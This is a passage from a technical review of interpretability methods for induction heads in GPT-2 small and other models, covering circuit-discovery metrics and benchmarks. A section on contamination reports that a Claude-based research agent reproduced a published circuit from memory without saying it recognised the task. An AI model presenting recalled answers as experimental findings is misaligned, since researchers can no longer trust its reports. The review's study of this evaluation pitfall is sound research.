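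The calculation is also fast. Wang rearranged it to use mostly 64-by-64 matrices instead of 768-by-768 ones, and mapped all 633 million possible connections in GPT-2 small in 15 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

Head 4.11 is the top K-composition writer into all five induction heads, so Wang describes the map as recovering the induction wiring blind. That is fair for the ranking of the writers, but he had already identified the induction heads by their attention on repeated tokens, which he could not have done from the weights alone.

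Wang then used the coefficients to group the heads. Comparing each one with chance was no help, because trained heads are rarely oriented at random. For K-composition, 55% of head pairs were at least two standard deviations above chance and another 34% were at least two below. He therefore compared each coefficient with others of the same type across the same number of layers:

z = (C − median) / (1.4826 · MAD)

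MAD is the median absolute deviation, which a few extreme values hardly affect. With a threshold that limits expected false positives to 5%, he kept 1,051 of the 28,512 possible connections. He linked two heads if at least one of the three types of composition passed the threshold, and gave the link more weight if two or three did.

The Louvain method, a standard algorithm for finding clusters in networks, then divided 133 of the 144 heads into groups of 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19. All five induction heads were in the group of 30, along with 4.11 and two of the name-mover heads from IOI, 9.6 and 9.9. Five heads drawn at random would share a group about 0.2% of the time. The algorithm makes some random choices, but it grouped the induction heads together in all ten of Wang's runs.

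Removing this group destroyed 94.7% of the induction gain, which shows that the grouping reflects something about how the model works. The map doesn't label its groups, so Wang chose this one because it contained the induction heads. He didn't remove any of the other four. His controls were random sets of heads, which are a weaker test than another real group. Removing the group of 38 would show whether GPT-2 small can copy without a different large set of closely coupled heads.

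### Deleting two directions from the residual stream

The same coefficients can rank directions in the residual stream instead of pairs of heads. Wang took the query, key, value and output matrices of every head, along with the embedding, position and unembedding matrices, and added them up so that each had equal weight:

S = sum over matrices X of X Xᵀ / ‖X‖²

For a direction *v* of length 1, vᵀ S v is its total squared coupling with all these matrices. The leading eigenvectors of S are therefore the directions the heads use most. Wang took the first ten and picked the two whose coupling with the position vectors was largest relative to their coupling with the token embeddings. He removed both from the residual stream before every layer and before the unembedding, so that no component could read them.

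He also deleted pairs of directions chosen in other ways:

| Deleted pair | Gain destroyed | First-block loss | Second-block loss | Added loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12.56 | 0.25 | – |
| Wang's pair | 92.3% | 12.84 | 11.89 | 1.6 nats |
| Directions in which activations vary most | 87.4% | 18.40 | 16.84 | 7.0 nats |
| Coordinates with the largest activations | 57.5% | 18.44 | 13.20 | 4.2 nats |
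| Directions in which position vectors vary most | 31.3% | 12.60 | 4.14 | 0.4 nats |
| Random | 0.2% | 12.58 | 0.27 | 0.1 nats |

Wang's pair hardly affects the first block but makes the second almost as hard to predict as the first, so the model almost stops copying. The two pairs based on activations also reduce the gain from repetition, but they raise the first-block loss by about 6 nats, which suggests general damage to the model.

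Even so, the deletion affects much more than copying. It adds 1.6 nats of loss on ordinary text, which cuts the typical probability of the correct token by 80%. Removing the group of 30 heads destroyed slightly more of the gain and added only 0.51 nats. Deleting 2 of 768 directions can do more general harm than removing a fifth of the heads because every head and neuron reads the same residual stream, and Wang chose the pair from the directions that heads use most.

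For the same reason, random directions are a weak baseline. The ten candidate directions form 45 pairs, and comparing the chosen pair with the other 44 would be more informative. Wang reports a similar comparison only for another model, Pythia-160m, where deleting the two leading directions removed 46% of the gain and deleting the two chosen for their position content removed 95.8%. This supports his selection rule, at least in Pythia.

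The rule assumes that copying relies on position, so the method doesn't establish this independently. The deletion also doesn't show which step fails, because previous-token heads and pointer arithmetic both depend on position information. Deleting the pair only from the input to the previous-token heads would help distinguish these possibilities.

### Splitting the connection between 4.11 and 5.5

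A single coefficient for a pair of heads can hide a narrow connection. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, therefore split heads in GPT-2 small into their singular components and scored each one separately. They started from connections that earlier work on IOI had established:

1. Write the head's matrix as a sum of 64 simpler ones, W = Σ s_i u_i v_iᵀ. Each of these reads one direction and writes one direction.
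2. Calculate C between each component and the other head.
3. Look for components that score far above the rest.
4. Delete such a component from the weights, and see whether the later head's attention changes.

The method worked well for two kinds of connection. One component of S-inhibition head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above the head's average for connection with the queries of name-mover head 9.9. Deleting the top component of an S-inhibition head usually lowered 9.9's preference for attending to the right name by 7% to 14%, but deleting the one in 7.3 did little. Two components of duplicate-token head 3.0 stood out in the head's connection with the S-inhibition heads' values.

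The connection from head 4.11 to head 5.5 was the exception, because Merullo and colleagues found no component in it that stood out. They therefore dropped K-composition from their main analysis and did not test it causally.

This doesn't contradict Wang's result. The squared coefficient for a whole writing head is the weighted average of the squared coefficients of its components:

C² = sum over l of q_l C_l²

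Suppose a head's 64 components have equal strength. If one has a C of 0.30 and the other 63 are at chance, the whole head has a C of 0.052. It also has a C of 0.052 if every component does. We therefore can't tell from the whole-head score whether one component stands out.

The connection from 4.11 to 5.5 may resemble the second case. An S-inhibition head needs only one direction to indicate which of two names to avoid, but a previous-token head probably needs many to indicate which of 50,257 tokens came before. This would also help explain why the two papers disagree about whole-head scores, since a connection that uses many directions raises the average, while the effect of one that uses few can be too small to notice. Merullo and colleagues found the scores noisy and often no higher for known IOI connections than for random heads, whereas Wang found 4.11 at the top of all five lists.

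The negative result may also reflect a limit of the decomposition. When several components of a matrix have nearly equal strength, the choice of directions is close to arbitrary, and a narrow signal could be spread over several of them. Decomposing the product of the two heads' matrices, W_QK W_OV, would be a more direct way to find shared directions. Either way, the lack of an outlier is weak evidence against K-composition, and Wang and colleagues' path patching supports K-composition between the same two heads in IOI.

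Merullo and colleagues also tested head 3.0 on long sequences of random tokens with some duplicates inserted. The output directions of its two leading components separated duplicated tokens from the others quite well. So GPT-2 small writes a "this token has occurred before" signal when the tokens are random, and the signal is simple enough to delete without removing the head. They didn't measure whether copying depends on this signal.

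### Learning simpler parts of the weights

A singular value decomposition gives at most 64 components per head, all perpendicular, and does not depend on the text the model processes. Parameter decomposition drops these restrictions and learns the components from data. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applies a version of it to all 72 attention and MLP weight matrices in GPT-2 small, learning 6,144 components for each matrix, or 442,368 in total.

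Each component *c* has a direction v_c that it reads and a direction u_c that it writes. A gate g_c, either 0 or 1, switches it off or on at each token. If the matrix receives the vector *x*, the components together produce

ŷ = sum over c of g_c (v_c · x) u_c

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on ordinary text and record the residual stream, along with the input and output of each matrix.
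2. Train an encoder that reads the stream at each token and switches on a small number of components. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that each feature also controls a piece of the weights.
3. Adjust everything so that the active components reproduce the matrix's output and the encoder's features reproduce the stream.
4. Connect components in different heads by how often they are active together and how closely the direction one writes matches the direction the other reads.

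Cao and colleagues used the result to study IOI. In head 5.5 they found a query component that responds to names and a key component that responds to tokens following names. Removing this pair from the weights suppressed the head's induction attention. They also found an output component of 5.5 that looked related to induction, and a separate induction probe supported this interpretation.

The pair can't be the whole matching mechanism, because in the sentence about Mary and John, a query for "a name" matches the key after "Mary" as well as the one after "John". Something else must favour the right one. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they found a component for "token following a name" but none for "token after John". The pair explains even less on random tokens, where 5.5 still matches "lamp" although it isn't a name. The head must use other components there, but it can't have a separate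 one for every token in the vocabulary, since the average is only 512 per matrix for each head.

They found an output component in head 3.0 that responds to repeated names and other repeated tokens. This component and the output component of 5.5 were among the strongest inputs to two value components of the S-inhibition head 8.6. In this account, 3.0 and 5.5 each pass information about the repeated name to 8.6. That agrees with the IOI circuit, but it doesn't show whether 3.0 also helps 5.5 find its position, as pointer arithmetic would require.

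Cao and colleagues' main text doesn't trace the key component of head 5.5 back to head 4.11. A key that responds to "tokens following names" must get information about the previous token from an earlier head, so 4.11 is an obvious candidate. Their interaction score could test this. Because the score allows many overlapping components, it might detect a connection where the singular vectors showed nothing.

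In the causal tests, removing a pair of components changed where a head attended, but that change doesn't measure how much copying the model lost. Cao and colleagues also tested more generally whether people could make sense of the components, using a language model as the judge. It picked the odd one out of five text examples 68% of the time, against 20% by chance. For GPT-2 small, however, that test covered a matrix in the first MLP and none of the attention heads relevant to this task.

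### Comparing the methods

Costs in the table are for GPT-2 small.

| Method | Unit of analysis | Cost | Heads recovered | Causal check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Edges between components | Up to about 32,000 runs | Unknown for this task in GPT-2 small | Patches each edge during the search |
| Edge attribution patching | Edges between components | A few forward and backward passes | Unknown for this task in GPT-2 small | Gradient estimate; needs patching to confirm |
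| Attention routing | One head's attention between two positions | One run, plus about a dozen to check | 4.11, 5.5 and 5.8 on nearly every short prompt | Removing 71 links lowers the logit by 4.42, against 0.09 for random links with less attention |
| Coupling map | Pairs of components | 15 seconds, without running the model | 4.11 as top writer into 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2 and 7.10; all six in one group of 30 | Removing the group destroys 94.7% of the gain |
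| Two-direction deletion | Directions in the residual stream | One decomposition, then a few runs to test | None; it selects directions | Destroys 92.3% of the gain, but adds 1.6 nats on ordinary text |
| Singular vectors | 64 components per head | One decomposition per head | Two components of 3.0; none stands out from 4.11 to 5.5 | Deletions affect attention in IOI; no test for 4.11 to 5.5 |
| Parameter decomposition | 442,368 learned weight components | Training on a large amount of text | Components in 5.5 and 3.0 | Deleting a pair suppresses 5.5's induction attention; no measurement of induction gain |

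## When does matching the known circuit show that a method works?

Researchers often support a new circuit-discovery method by showing that it finds components that earlier studies found by hand. Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, made this their first research question, and used IOI and greater-than in GPT-2 to answer it. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *S3martCirc*, also asked whether their method could recover known circuits, using IOI and a task of completing acronyms. The full argument is:

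1. Researchers know which circuit the model uses for the task.
2. A good method recovers that circuit.
3. A bad method usually doesn't.
4. So a method that recovers the circuit is probably good.

The conclusion depends on the claim about bad methods, which is easy to leave out. If bad methods match the published circuit as often as good ones do, a match is no evidence that a method is good. For the repeated-token task in GPT-2 small, all three premises are at best partly true.

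### Precision and recall against two lists

Suppose a method returns heads 4.11, 5.1, 5.5, 6.9 and 7.10 for the repeated-token task. Its precision is the share of these heads that appear on a reference list, and its recall is the share of the list that it returned, so both depend on which list we use.

The IOI list consists of the previous-token and induction heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit: 2.2, 4.11, 5.5, 5.8, 5.9 and 6.9. The behavioural list consists of 4.11 and the five heads with the highest induction scores: 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2 and 7.10.

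| Heads returned | Precision, IOI list | Recall, IOI list | Precision, behavioural list | Recall, behavioural list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.11, 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 4.11, 5.5, 5.8 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2, 7.10 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

The invented method looks mediocre against the IOI list and excellent against the behavioural one. The choice of list can also reverse a ranking. The three heads that attention routing found on nearly every short prompt (4.11, 5.5 and 5.8) score higher than the invented method against the IOI list but lower against the behavioural list. Wang's group of 30 heads contains all five heads that the invented method returned, so against that group the method's precision would be 1.00 and its recall 0.17.

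None of these scores is likely to be due to luck. Five heads drawn at random from 144 would include three or more from the IOI list about once in 2,500 tries. So a match rules out some failures, such as a bug that scrambles the head numbers.

But random heads are a weak comparison. The last row of the table lists the five heads with the highest induction scores, which take no interventions to measure. On the behavioural list, this ranking does exactly as well as the invented method, because researchers used the same measurement to compile most of that list. The ranking misses 4.11, however, and identifies no connections.

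A match is more informative when the method and the list of known heads rest on different kinds of evidence. Wang picked out head 4.11 from the weights alone, while Wang and colleagues had found it by path patching on English sentences. The two procedures share little that could have led both to the same wrong head.

### How reliable are the lists?

This task has no ground truth, because nobody has a complete account of how GPT-2 small copies tokens. A published list of circuit components is a reference that records what particular researchers found with particular prompts, interventions and thresholds. Wang and colleagues' list describes how GPT-2 small chooses between two names, and they never offered it as a standard for judging circuits that copy random tokens.

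Even for IOI, researchers use different versions of the circuit. Wang and colleagues' original has 26 heads. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) uses 18 heads, and *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) uses 15. A method that returned the original circuit exactly would have a precision of at most 15/26, or 0.58, against the 15-head version.

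The labels on a list can also be doubtful. Earlier researchers had described head 2.6 in Pythia-160M as a previous-token head. Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 passages from the model's training data and found that the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time, even when they ignored attention to the start token. Scoring against the earlier label would penalize an automated system for declining to call 2.6 a previous-token head, despite this evidence.

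The IOI and behavioural lists contain only attention heads, so a method that returns an MLP loses precision even if the MLP matters. Wang's ablations show that some MLP neurons matter for copying.

### Several circuits can be equally good

A good method may not recover the known circuit, because some of the model's heads are redundant. GPT-2 small copies almost as well without head 4.11, so a method that returned a likely substitute, such as head 2.2, could score lower even though the circuit it found works.

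The best measurement of this problem comes from Pythia models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a copying task in which a prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, after which the model should produce the target. They drew the words from four bands of frequency in the training data, plus a mixture weighted by frequency. For each of these five conditions, they ran ACDC on three fresh samples of prompts in each of five models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

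They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. In Pythia-160m, which has as many layers and heads as GPT-2 small, two circuits from the same frequency band had an average index of 0.59, which means that circuits of equal size shared about 74% of their edges. If a researcher published one of these circuits and then ran the same algorithm on new prompts of the same kind, the new circuit would have a precision and recall of only about 0.74 against the published one. In Pythia-1.4b, the index was 0.39, which gives a precision and recall of about 0.56.

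The differing edges had little effect on performance. Circuits did as well on another sample's prompts as on their own, with an average accuracy ratio between 0.99 and 1.02 for each model. Circuits from different frequency bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band, which might suggest that the model copies rare and common words differently. To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges that every condition shared and added those found only in one band. In Pythia-160m, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.30 on that band and by 0.28 on the others, while random edges raised it by 0.03. In every model but the smallest, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the fully shared edges and the whole circuit.

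These comparisons could have missed a real difference between mechanisms, so the researchers also trained small transformers to copy from the prompt when given one cue and answer from memory when given another. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for copying and for answering from memory, and the same comparison of circuits detected the difference.

The results come from one preprint, mostly from one algorithm, and only from Pythia, so GPT-2 small might have more or fewer interchangeable edges. In Pythia-1.4b, every condition shared all 25 heads that attended from the last word to the answer, so matching a list of heads is a fairer test of a method than matching a list of edges, at least for the most important heads.

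### Scoring by behaviour

We can avoid the problem of substitutes by asking how well the returned circuit performs. Seth and colleagues define faithfulness as

F = (y_circuit − y_corrupt) / (y_clean − y_corrupt)

Here *y* is a measure of performance, such as a logit difference. Its three values are for the circuit alone, the full model on the corrupted prompt, and the full model on the original prompt. A score of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the full model.

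The whole model scores 1 by definition, so faithfulness is meaningful only at a given circuit size. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues introduced in 2025, therefore plots faithfulness against size. Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, describe its two summary scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and the circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and perfect faithfulness. If *k* is the share of the model that the circuit keeps,

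CPR = ∫ F(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − F(k)| dk

Higher CPR and lower CMD are better. The two metrics can rank methods differently because a circuit can outperform the full model. For example, the IOI circuit without its two negative heads has about 1.14 times the full model's logit difference. Leaving these heads out improves a method's CPR but worsens its CMD, which treats the extra 0.14 as an error. CMD is better for learning how the model works, and CPR is better for finding the components that help most.

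Induction gain is awkward to use in these formulas because it also depends on the first block. A circuit that copied exactly as well as GPT-2 small but gave every token the same probability in the first block would have a faithfulness of only about 0.86. It is better to base the score on second-block loss and report first-block loss separately.

Behavioural scores also depend on which connections the researcher keeps when testing the circuit. Edge-level scoring keeps only the connections the method selected. Source-level scoring keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected edge. If a method selects only the edge from 4.11 to 5.5's keys, source-level scoring lets 4.11 send its output to all later components. Bayat Makou and colleagues applied both kinds of scoring to the edges shared by all conditions. Source-level accuracy was higher in every model, by 0.22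 in the smallest and 0.85 in the largest, on a scale from 0 to 1. A badly chosen set of edges can therefore still look faithful under source-level scoring.

Some researchers remove the circuit instead of keeping it, which tests whether the circuit is necessary. On the acronym task, removing the circuit found by Zheng and colleagues' method lowered GPT-2's accuracy by 97.5%, compared with 54.7% for the best rival method. But a method could also score high by finding components that the model needs for nearly everything, and the three measures in that comparison (circuit size, accuracy and the logit of the model's own answer) would not reveal this.

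### Six algorithms on IOI

Seth and colleagues built CircuitKIT, a software library that runs different discovery algorithms in a common format. Their comparison on IOI in GPT-2 small shows why a single score isn't enough. It covers edge attribution patching (EAP), its integrated-gradients version (EAP-IG), a version that follows a curved path between the two prompts (EAP-GP), and ACDC. It also covers IBCircuit, which learns how much noise each component can tolerate, and CD-T, which splits every activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and traces the relevant part forwards.

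In the table, "patching" is faithfulness when the components outside the circuit receive values from the corrupted prompt, and "ablation" is faithfulness when they output zero. "Known heads" is the number of the 15 reference heads that are among the algorithm's 15 highest-ranked components.

| Algorithm | Patching | Ablation | Known heads | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 | 66 s |
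| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 | 87 s |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 | 140 s |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 | 3,322 s |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 | 63 s |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 | 25 s |

EAP-GP found more of the known heads than any other method but ranked fifth on ablation, while CD-T found none of them and ranked first. A paper that reported only overlap or only ablation would therefore recommend a different method depending on which measure it used.

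Seth and colleagues conclude that CD-T found a faithful circuit unlike the one in the literature. That may be too strong, because the overlap covers only the top 15 components, while the faithfulness scores cover the whole circuit. In their tests on other models, the setting that determined circuit size kept about 70% of the components, which would be 109 of GPT-2 small's 156 heads and MLPs. A circuit that large could well contain many of the known heads below the top 15, and its size would make a perfect patching score less impressive. Also, 12 of CD-T's top 15 components are MLPs, which the reference circuit doesn't include.

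ACDC's poor result is also partly due to the scoring, as Seth and colleagues note. ACDC determines how many edges to keep, but this comparison converted its output into a fixed number of heads and MLPs. Bayat Makou and colleagues, who scored edges at the circuit size ACDC produced, got the opposite ranking. On copying in Pythia-160m, ACDC's circuits reached 92% accuracy, while EAP-IG's circuits of the same size reached 15%. The two studies also used different tasks and models, so neither result settles which algorithm is better.

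CircuitKIT can run four further checks: whether the circuit stays the same on new samples, whether its score stays similar when the prompts are changed, whether it beats other circuits of the same size, and whether it works on a related task. Seth and colleagues ran two of these on EAP-IG's circuit for IOI in GPT-2 small. Circuits from three samples had an average Jaccard index of 0.80, and the circuit scored 2.1 times as high as a random one. An index of 0.80 is good, but if each circuit kept 70% of the components, random circuits would have an index of 0.54, so much of the overlap would be expected by chance. The comparison of the six algorithms used a single random seed, so small differences between them mean little.

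### Contamination

Even a bad method can match the known circuit if it already has the answer. This is a risk for systems that use a language model to run experiments and interpret the results. Haklay and colleagues built one on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model from Anthropic. They gave the system prompts for a task and a list of the components in a published circuit, and it ran experiments to work out what each component did. On six tasks from earlier papers, its explanations often agreed with the published ones.

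The researchers then asked Claude what it knew about the IOI circuit, without any experiments. It named 2.2 and 4.11 as previous-token heads and 5.5, 5.8, 5.9 and 6.9 as induction heads, which matches the full IOI list from the worked example, with a precision and recall of 1.00. It also listed 1.4 and 2.2 as duplicate-token heads, which Wang and colleagues' circuit does not, but a score based on the previous-token and induction heads would not reveal these mistakes.

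This kind of contamination is hard to notice. During the experiments, Claude never said it recognised the task, and most of its explanations used different terms from the original paper. The explanations were also imperfect, so an imperfect score doesn't show that a system worked the answer out for itself.

Haklay and colleagues tested how much Claude relied on its experimental results by mixing them with shuffled versions. Claude's accuracy on IOI hardly changed until the shuffled results made up more than about 70% of the mixture, and then it fell substantially. Memory alone can't explain that fall, but the test doesn't show whether Claude's accuracy at lower noise levels came from memory or from detecting the pattern despite the noise.

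An ordinary algorithm can't have memorized the published circuit, but its developers already know which heads to expect. A researcher who tries several thresholds and keeps the one that returns heads 4.11 and 5.5 has used the known circuit to tune the method. Bayat Makou and colleagues avoided this by choosing thresholds based only on circuit size and faithfulness.

They had little choice, since no reference circuit existed for their task. Haklay and colleagues also propose a score that doesn't need a published circuit. They swap the QK or OV matrices of two heads and measure how much the model's predictions change. Swapping two heads that a system puts in the same group should change the predictions less than swapping heads from different groups. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the published groups scored 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, and random groups averaged −0.28. But in Pythia-160M, the score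 was almost unrelated to agreement with the published groups. It also tests only whether heads are grouped well, so a system could group them correctly and still describe their function wrongly.

### Models with built-in circuits

Researchers can get a real ground truth by building the circuit themselves. Tracr, a compiler that Google DeepMind researchers released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The small models in InterpBench, a 2024 collection, were instead trained so that chosen components carry out a specified algorithm, which gives their weights a more natural structure than Tracr's. In both cases, researchers know the intended connections in advance, so they can measure precision and recall for edges as well as heads.

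For the repeated-token task, the most useful test would compare two models that behave the same way, one using K-composition to find the next token and the other using pointer arithmetic. Both would copy perfectly and have the same induction scores, so a method could distinguish them only by identifying the connections correctly. No published list of GPT-2 small's induction heads allows such a test, because nobody has established which mechanism each head uses.

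Built models are too tidy to be a realistic test. In a compiled model, each head does one job, and no other head can replace it unless the program includes a spare. GPT-2 small has heads with overlapping functions, heads with several jobs, and later components that compensate for damage to earlier ones. A method could therefore succeed on a built model and still fail on GPT-2 small, though failure on a built model would reveal a serious problem. Adding a second previous-token head to the built model would make the test more realistic, since a good method should then report both heads or show that either is sufficient.

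### A protocol for the repeated-token task

A fair test of a method on GPT-2 small could combine these ideas as follows.

1. Draw blocks of 128 random tokens without repeats, and use separate prompts for discovery and testing. For each prompt, make a corrupted version with an unrelated first block. Add a smaller set of prompts like the "red lamp … green lamp" example, since the standard prompts hide the difference between 5.1 and 5.5.

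2. Run the method on five fresh samples. Report how often each head and edge appears, and score both the individual circuits and the one made up of components found in most runs.

3. Fix the circuit sizes in advance, for example 5, 10, 20 and 40 heads, or 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 edges. Don't adjust any setting after comparing the output with a published list.

4. Measure the second-block loss with only the circuit intact, and again with only the circuit removed. Do this with mean and resample ablation, and report any disagreement between them. Leave the MLPs intact if the method selects only heads. For a method that selects edges, keep only those edges and not everything their sources write. Report the first-block loss and the loss on ordinary text alongside each result.

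5. Compare the circuit with 100 random ones that have the same number of heads in each layer. Also compare it with the heads that have the highest induction and previous-token scores. A complicated method should beat this simple ranking on at least one of the measures, or find connections that the ranking can't provide.

6. Give precision and recall against the IOI list and the behavioural list separately. When the method returns a head that is on neither list, test whether it can stand in for one that is. If the circuit copies as well with 2.2 as with 4.11, count either as correct.

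7. Score the connections against direct measurements, since there is no agreed map. The five main induction heads have 360 possible connections from earlier heads to their keys, and as many again to their queries and to their values. Path patching all 1,080 one at a time is feasible in a model this small. It would miss connections that can replace one another, so the researcher should also patch the outputs of 2.2, 3.3 and 4.11 together.

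8. If the method uses a language model, shuffle the order of the heads within each layer before it starts. The heads in a layer simply add their outputs together, so GPT-2 small behaves the same in any order, but a recited "5.5" will probably refer to the wrong head. Run the system once more with shuffled experimental results, to see how much of its answer it can produce without evidence.

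## Do the findings carry over to ordinary text and other models?

Results from one small model on random tokens could fail to generalise in three ways. GPT-2 small's induction heads might do little on ordinary text. Other models might copy with different heads or a different mechanism. Even if induction heads copy text in every model, they might not explain how a model learns a task from examples in its prompt.

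### The same heads on ordinary text

Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are the clearest case of heads that work on both kinds of text, since Wang and colleagues identified them in both. In a repeated block, copying the token they attend to gives the right answer. In the IOI sentence about Mary and John, that token is "went", but the word after the second "John" is "gave", so copying would be wrong. The attention pattern is the same, but here later heads use the output only as a sign that a name has been repeated.

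Something similar probably happens in the greater-than task. The prompt contains "17" twice, in "1732" and again at the end, so an induction head at the second "17" should attend to "32", the number the model needs for its comparison. This would explain why four of the five main induction heads are in that circuit. In both tasks, a high induction score is a good guide to where a head attends, but not to how later layers use its output.

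The induction heads matter less for ordinary text than for copying. Removing the five main ones raises GPT-2 small's average loss on ordinary text by only 0.09 nats. The effect could be larger on the minority of tokens that continue a repeated phrase. If the whole increase fell on one token in twenty, the loss on those tokens would rise by 1.8 nats on average.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick tested more directly whether different tasks share components in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023). They compared IOI with a task called Colored Objects, in which a prompt lists three objects ("a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter") and asks for the colour of one of them. A worked example before the question shows the model that the answer should be a colour. GPT-2 small performs poorly on this task, so they used GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads.

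An initial check showed that GPT-2 medium also has the IOI circuit, with one difference. GPT-2 small's negative heads lower the logit of the right name, but head 19.1 in GPT-2 medium attends only to the second occurrence of the repeated name and lowers that name's logit, which helps the model. This head was the most important one for the logit difference.

Merullo and colleagues then used path patching to find the most important heads for each task. Of the 32 heads important for at least one task, 25 (78%) were important for both. Random sets of the same size would share about two heads. In Colored Objects, induction heads such as 9.3 and duplicate-token heads such as 6.4 detect that "pencil" has occurred before, much as they detect a repeated name in IOI. But other heads then use this information to direct the mover heads towards the right colour, whereas in IOI the inhibition heads direct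 the mover heads away from the wrong name.

GPT-2 medium named the right colour only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their signal over all the colours. When the researchers adjusted four middle-layer heads to act as they do in IOI, accuracy rose to 93.7%. This is good causal evidence that the last steps of the IOI circuit also work on quite different text. The evidence that the two tasks use the same induction heads is less direct, because it comes from path patching on each task separately.

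### The same ablation in other models

Olsson and colleagues described induction as a universal attention pattern, meaning that it forms in many different models. Models can share the pattern and still depend on it to different degrees. Wang measured this dependence by repeating his ablations in other models. In each, he removed the five heads with the highest induction scores, and then the whole group of closely coupled heads that contained most or all of those five.

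The table gives the share of the induction gain that each removal destroyed. The last two columns are medians for random sets as large as the whole group. Wang drew new random sets for this comparison, so the figures for GPT-2 small differ slightly from those in his main experiment.

| Model | Five induction heads | Whole group | Size of group | Random, matched by layer | Random, outside the group |
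|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 60.8% | 94.7% | 30 of 144 | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 4.7% | 93.4% | 47 of 384 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 3.6% | 108.5% | 184 of 720 | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 41.3% | 97.1% | 443 of 1,024 | 90.5% | 2.9% |

The 60.8% figure clearly doesn't carry over to GPT-2 medium and large, which still copy fairly well without their top five heads, although the 4.7% figure understates the damage. In GPT-2 medium, the ablation raised the second-block loss from 0.20 to 0.62 nats, so the typical probability of the correct token fell from 0.82 to 0.54. After the same ablation in GPT-2 small, that probability was about one in 2,100.

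Removing five of the 1,024 heads in Pythia-2.8B, the largest of the four models, destroyed 41.3% of the gain. The small effects in GPT-2 medium and large therefore can't be fully explained by five heads being a smaller share of a larger model. Wang attributes these small effects to other heads compensating for the removed ones.

The choice of heads may also matter. Wang's top five for GPT-2 medium include head 18.5, which Merullo and colleagues identified as a mover head, but not 9.3, which they identified as an induction head. A late head that copies a token already predicted by earlier heads can have a high induction score without being essential. Removing every head above a fixed induction score would compare the models more fairly than removing five from each.

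Removing the whole group eliminated more than 90% of the gain in every model in the table, but the random controls show that this result is more informative in some models than in others. It is clearest in GPT-2 medium, where the group is 12% of the heads and removing random sets of the same size had almost no effect.

In GPT-2 large, the group contains a quarter of the model's heads, and removing any quarter of the heads does general damage. Removing random sets destroyed more than 20% of the gain. Removing the group destroyed 108.5%, a figure above 100% because the second block became harder to predict than the first. It also added 4.8 nats to the loss on ordinary text. The group still matters much more than other heads, but some of the 108.5% arises because the model was badly damaged overall.

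The 90.5% for Pythia-2.8B has a different cause. The group contains more than half the heads in 17 of the model's layers, so those layers have too few other heads for a separate control. Wang had to include 222 heads from the group itself, which meant the control removed half of the group it was supposed to leave intact.

The other, more useful control for Pythia-2.8B removed 443 of the 581 heads outside the group and typically destroyed only 2.9% of the gain. The group and the remaining 138 heads can therefore copy almost as well as the full model. This comes closer to showing that a group is sufficient than any result for GPT-2 small, although the group is not a small circuit, since it contains 43% of the model's heads.

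The test failed on GPT-Neo-125M, a model about the size of GPT-2 small. Removing the model's group destroyed 101.3% of the gain, but removing random sets from outside the group also destroyed 63.5%. Wang treats this model as a caveat, not as evidence.

These ablations don't show whether the models find the next token in the same way. Pythia adds no position vectors to the residual stream, so it can't use the simplest form of pointer arithmetic. It still copies the repeated tokens, so the task doesn't require this mechanism, but GPT-2 small may use it.

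Wang's deletion of two position-related directions is also less informative in Pythia. It removed 82% to 96% of the gain in three GPT-2 and three Pythia models, but it also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.3 to 3.4 nats in the GPT-2 models and by 8.1 to 9.7 nats in the Pythia models. An increase of 8.1 nats makes the correct token about 3,000 times less probable, so the Pythia models had lost far more than the ability to copy.

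### Retrained copies of GPT-2 small

Even two models with the same design and training text can differ, because training starts from random weights set by the seed. The heads in a layer can come in any order, so head numbers don't correspond between such models. It is more useful to check whether each model has heads with the same roles in roughly the same layers.

In very small models, the same head roles appear across training runs, but the number and location of the heads vary. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) compared four training runs of a two-layer transformer. Two runs produced one previous-token head and one induction head, and the other two produced two of each. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that previous-token heads in copies of Pythia-14M developed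 at similar times during training but in different places.

How heads work is also somewhat consistent across training runs. Singh and colleagues retrained their small image-labelling model from different seeds. Across 40 heads from five seeds, stronger induction heads were again more accurate on their own.

For GPT-2 small itself, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained five copies on 9 billion tokens of web text, along with many smaller models. They scored each head by finding the most similar head in the same layer of every other copy:

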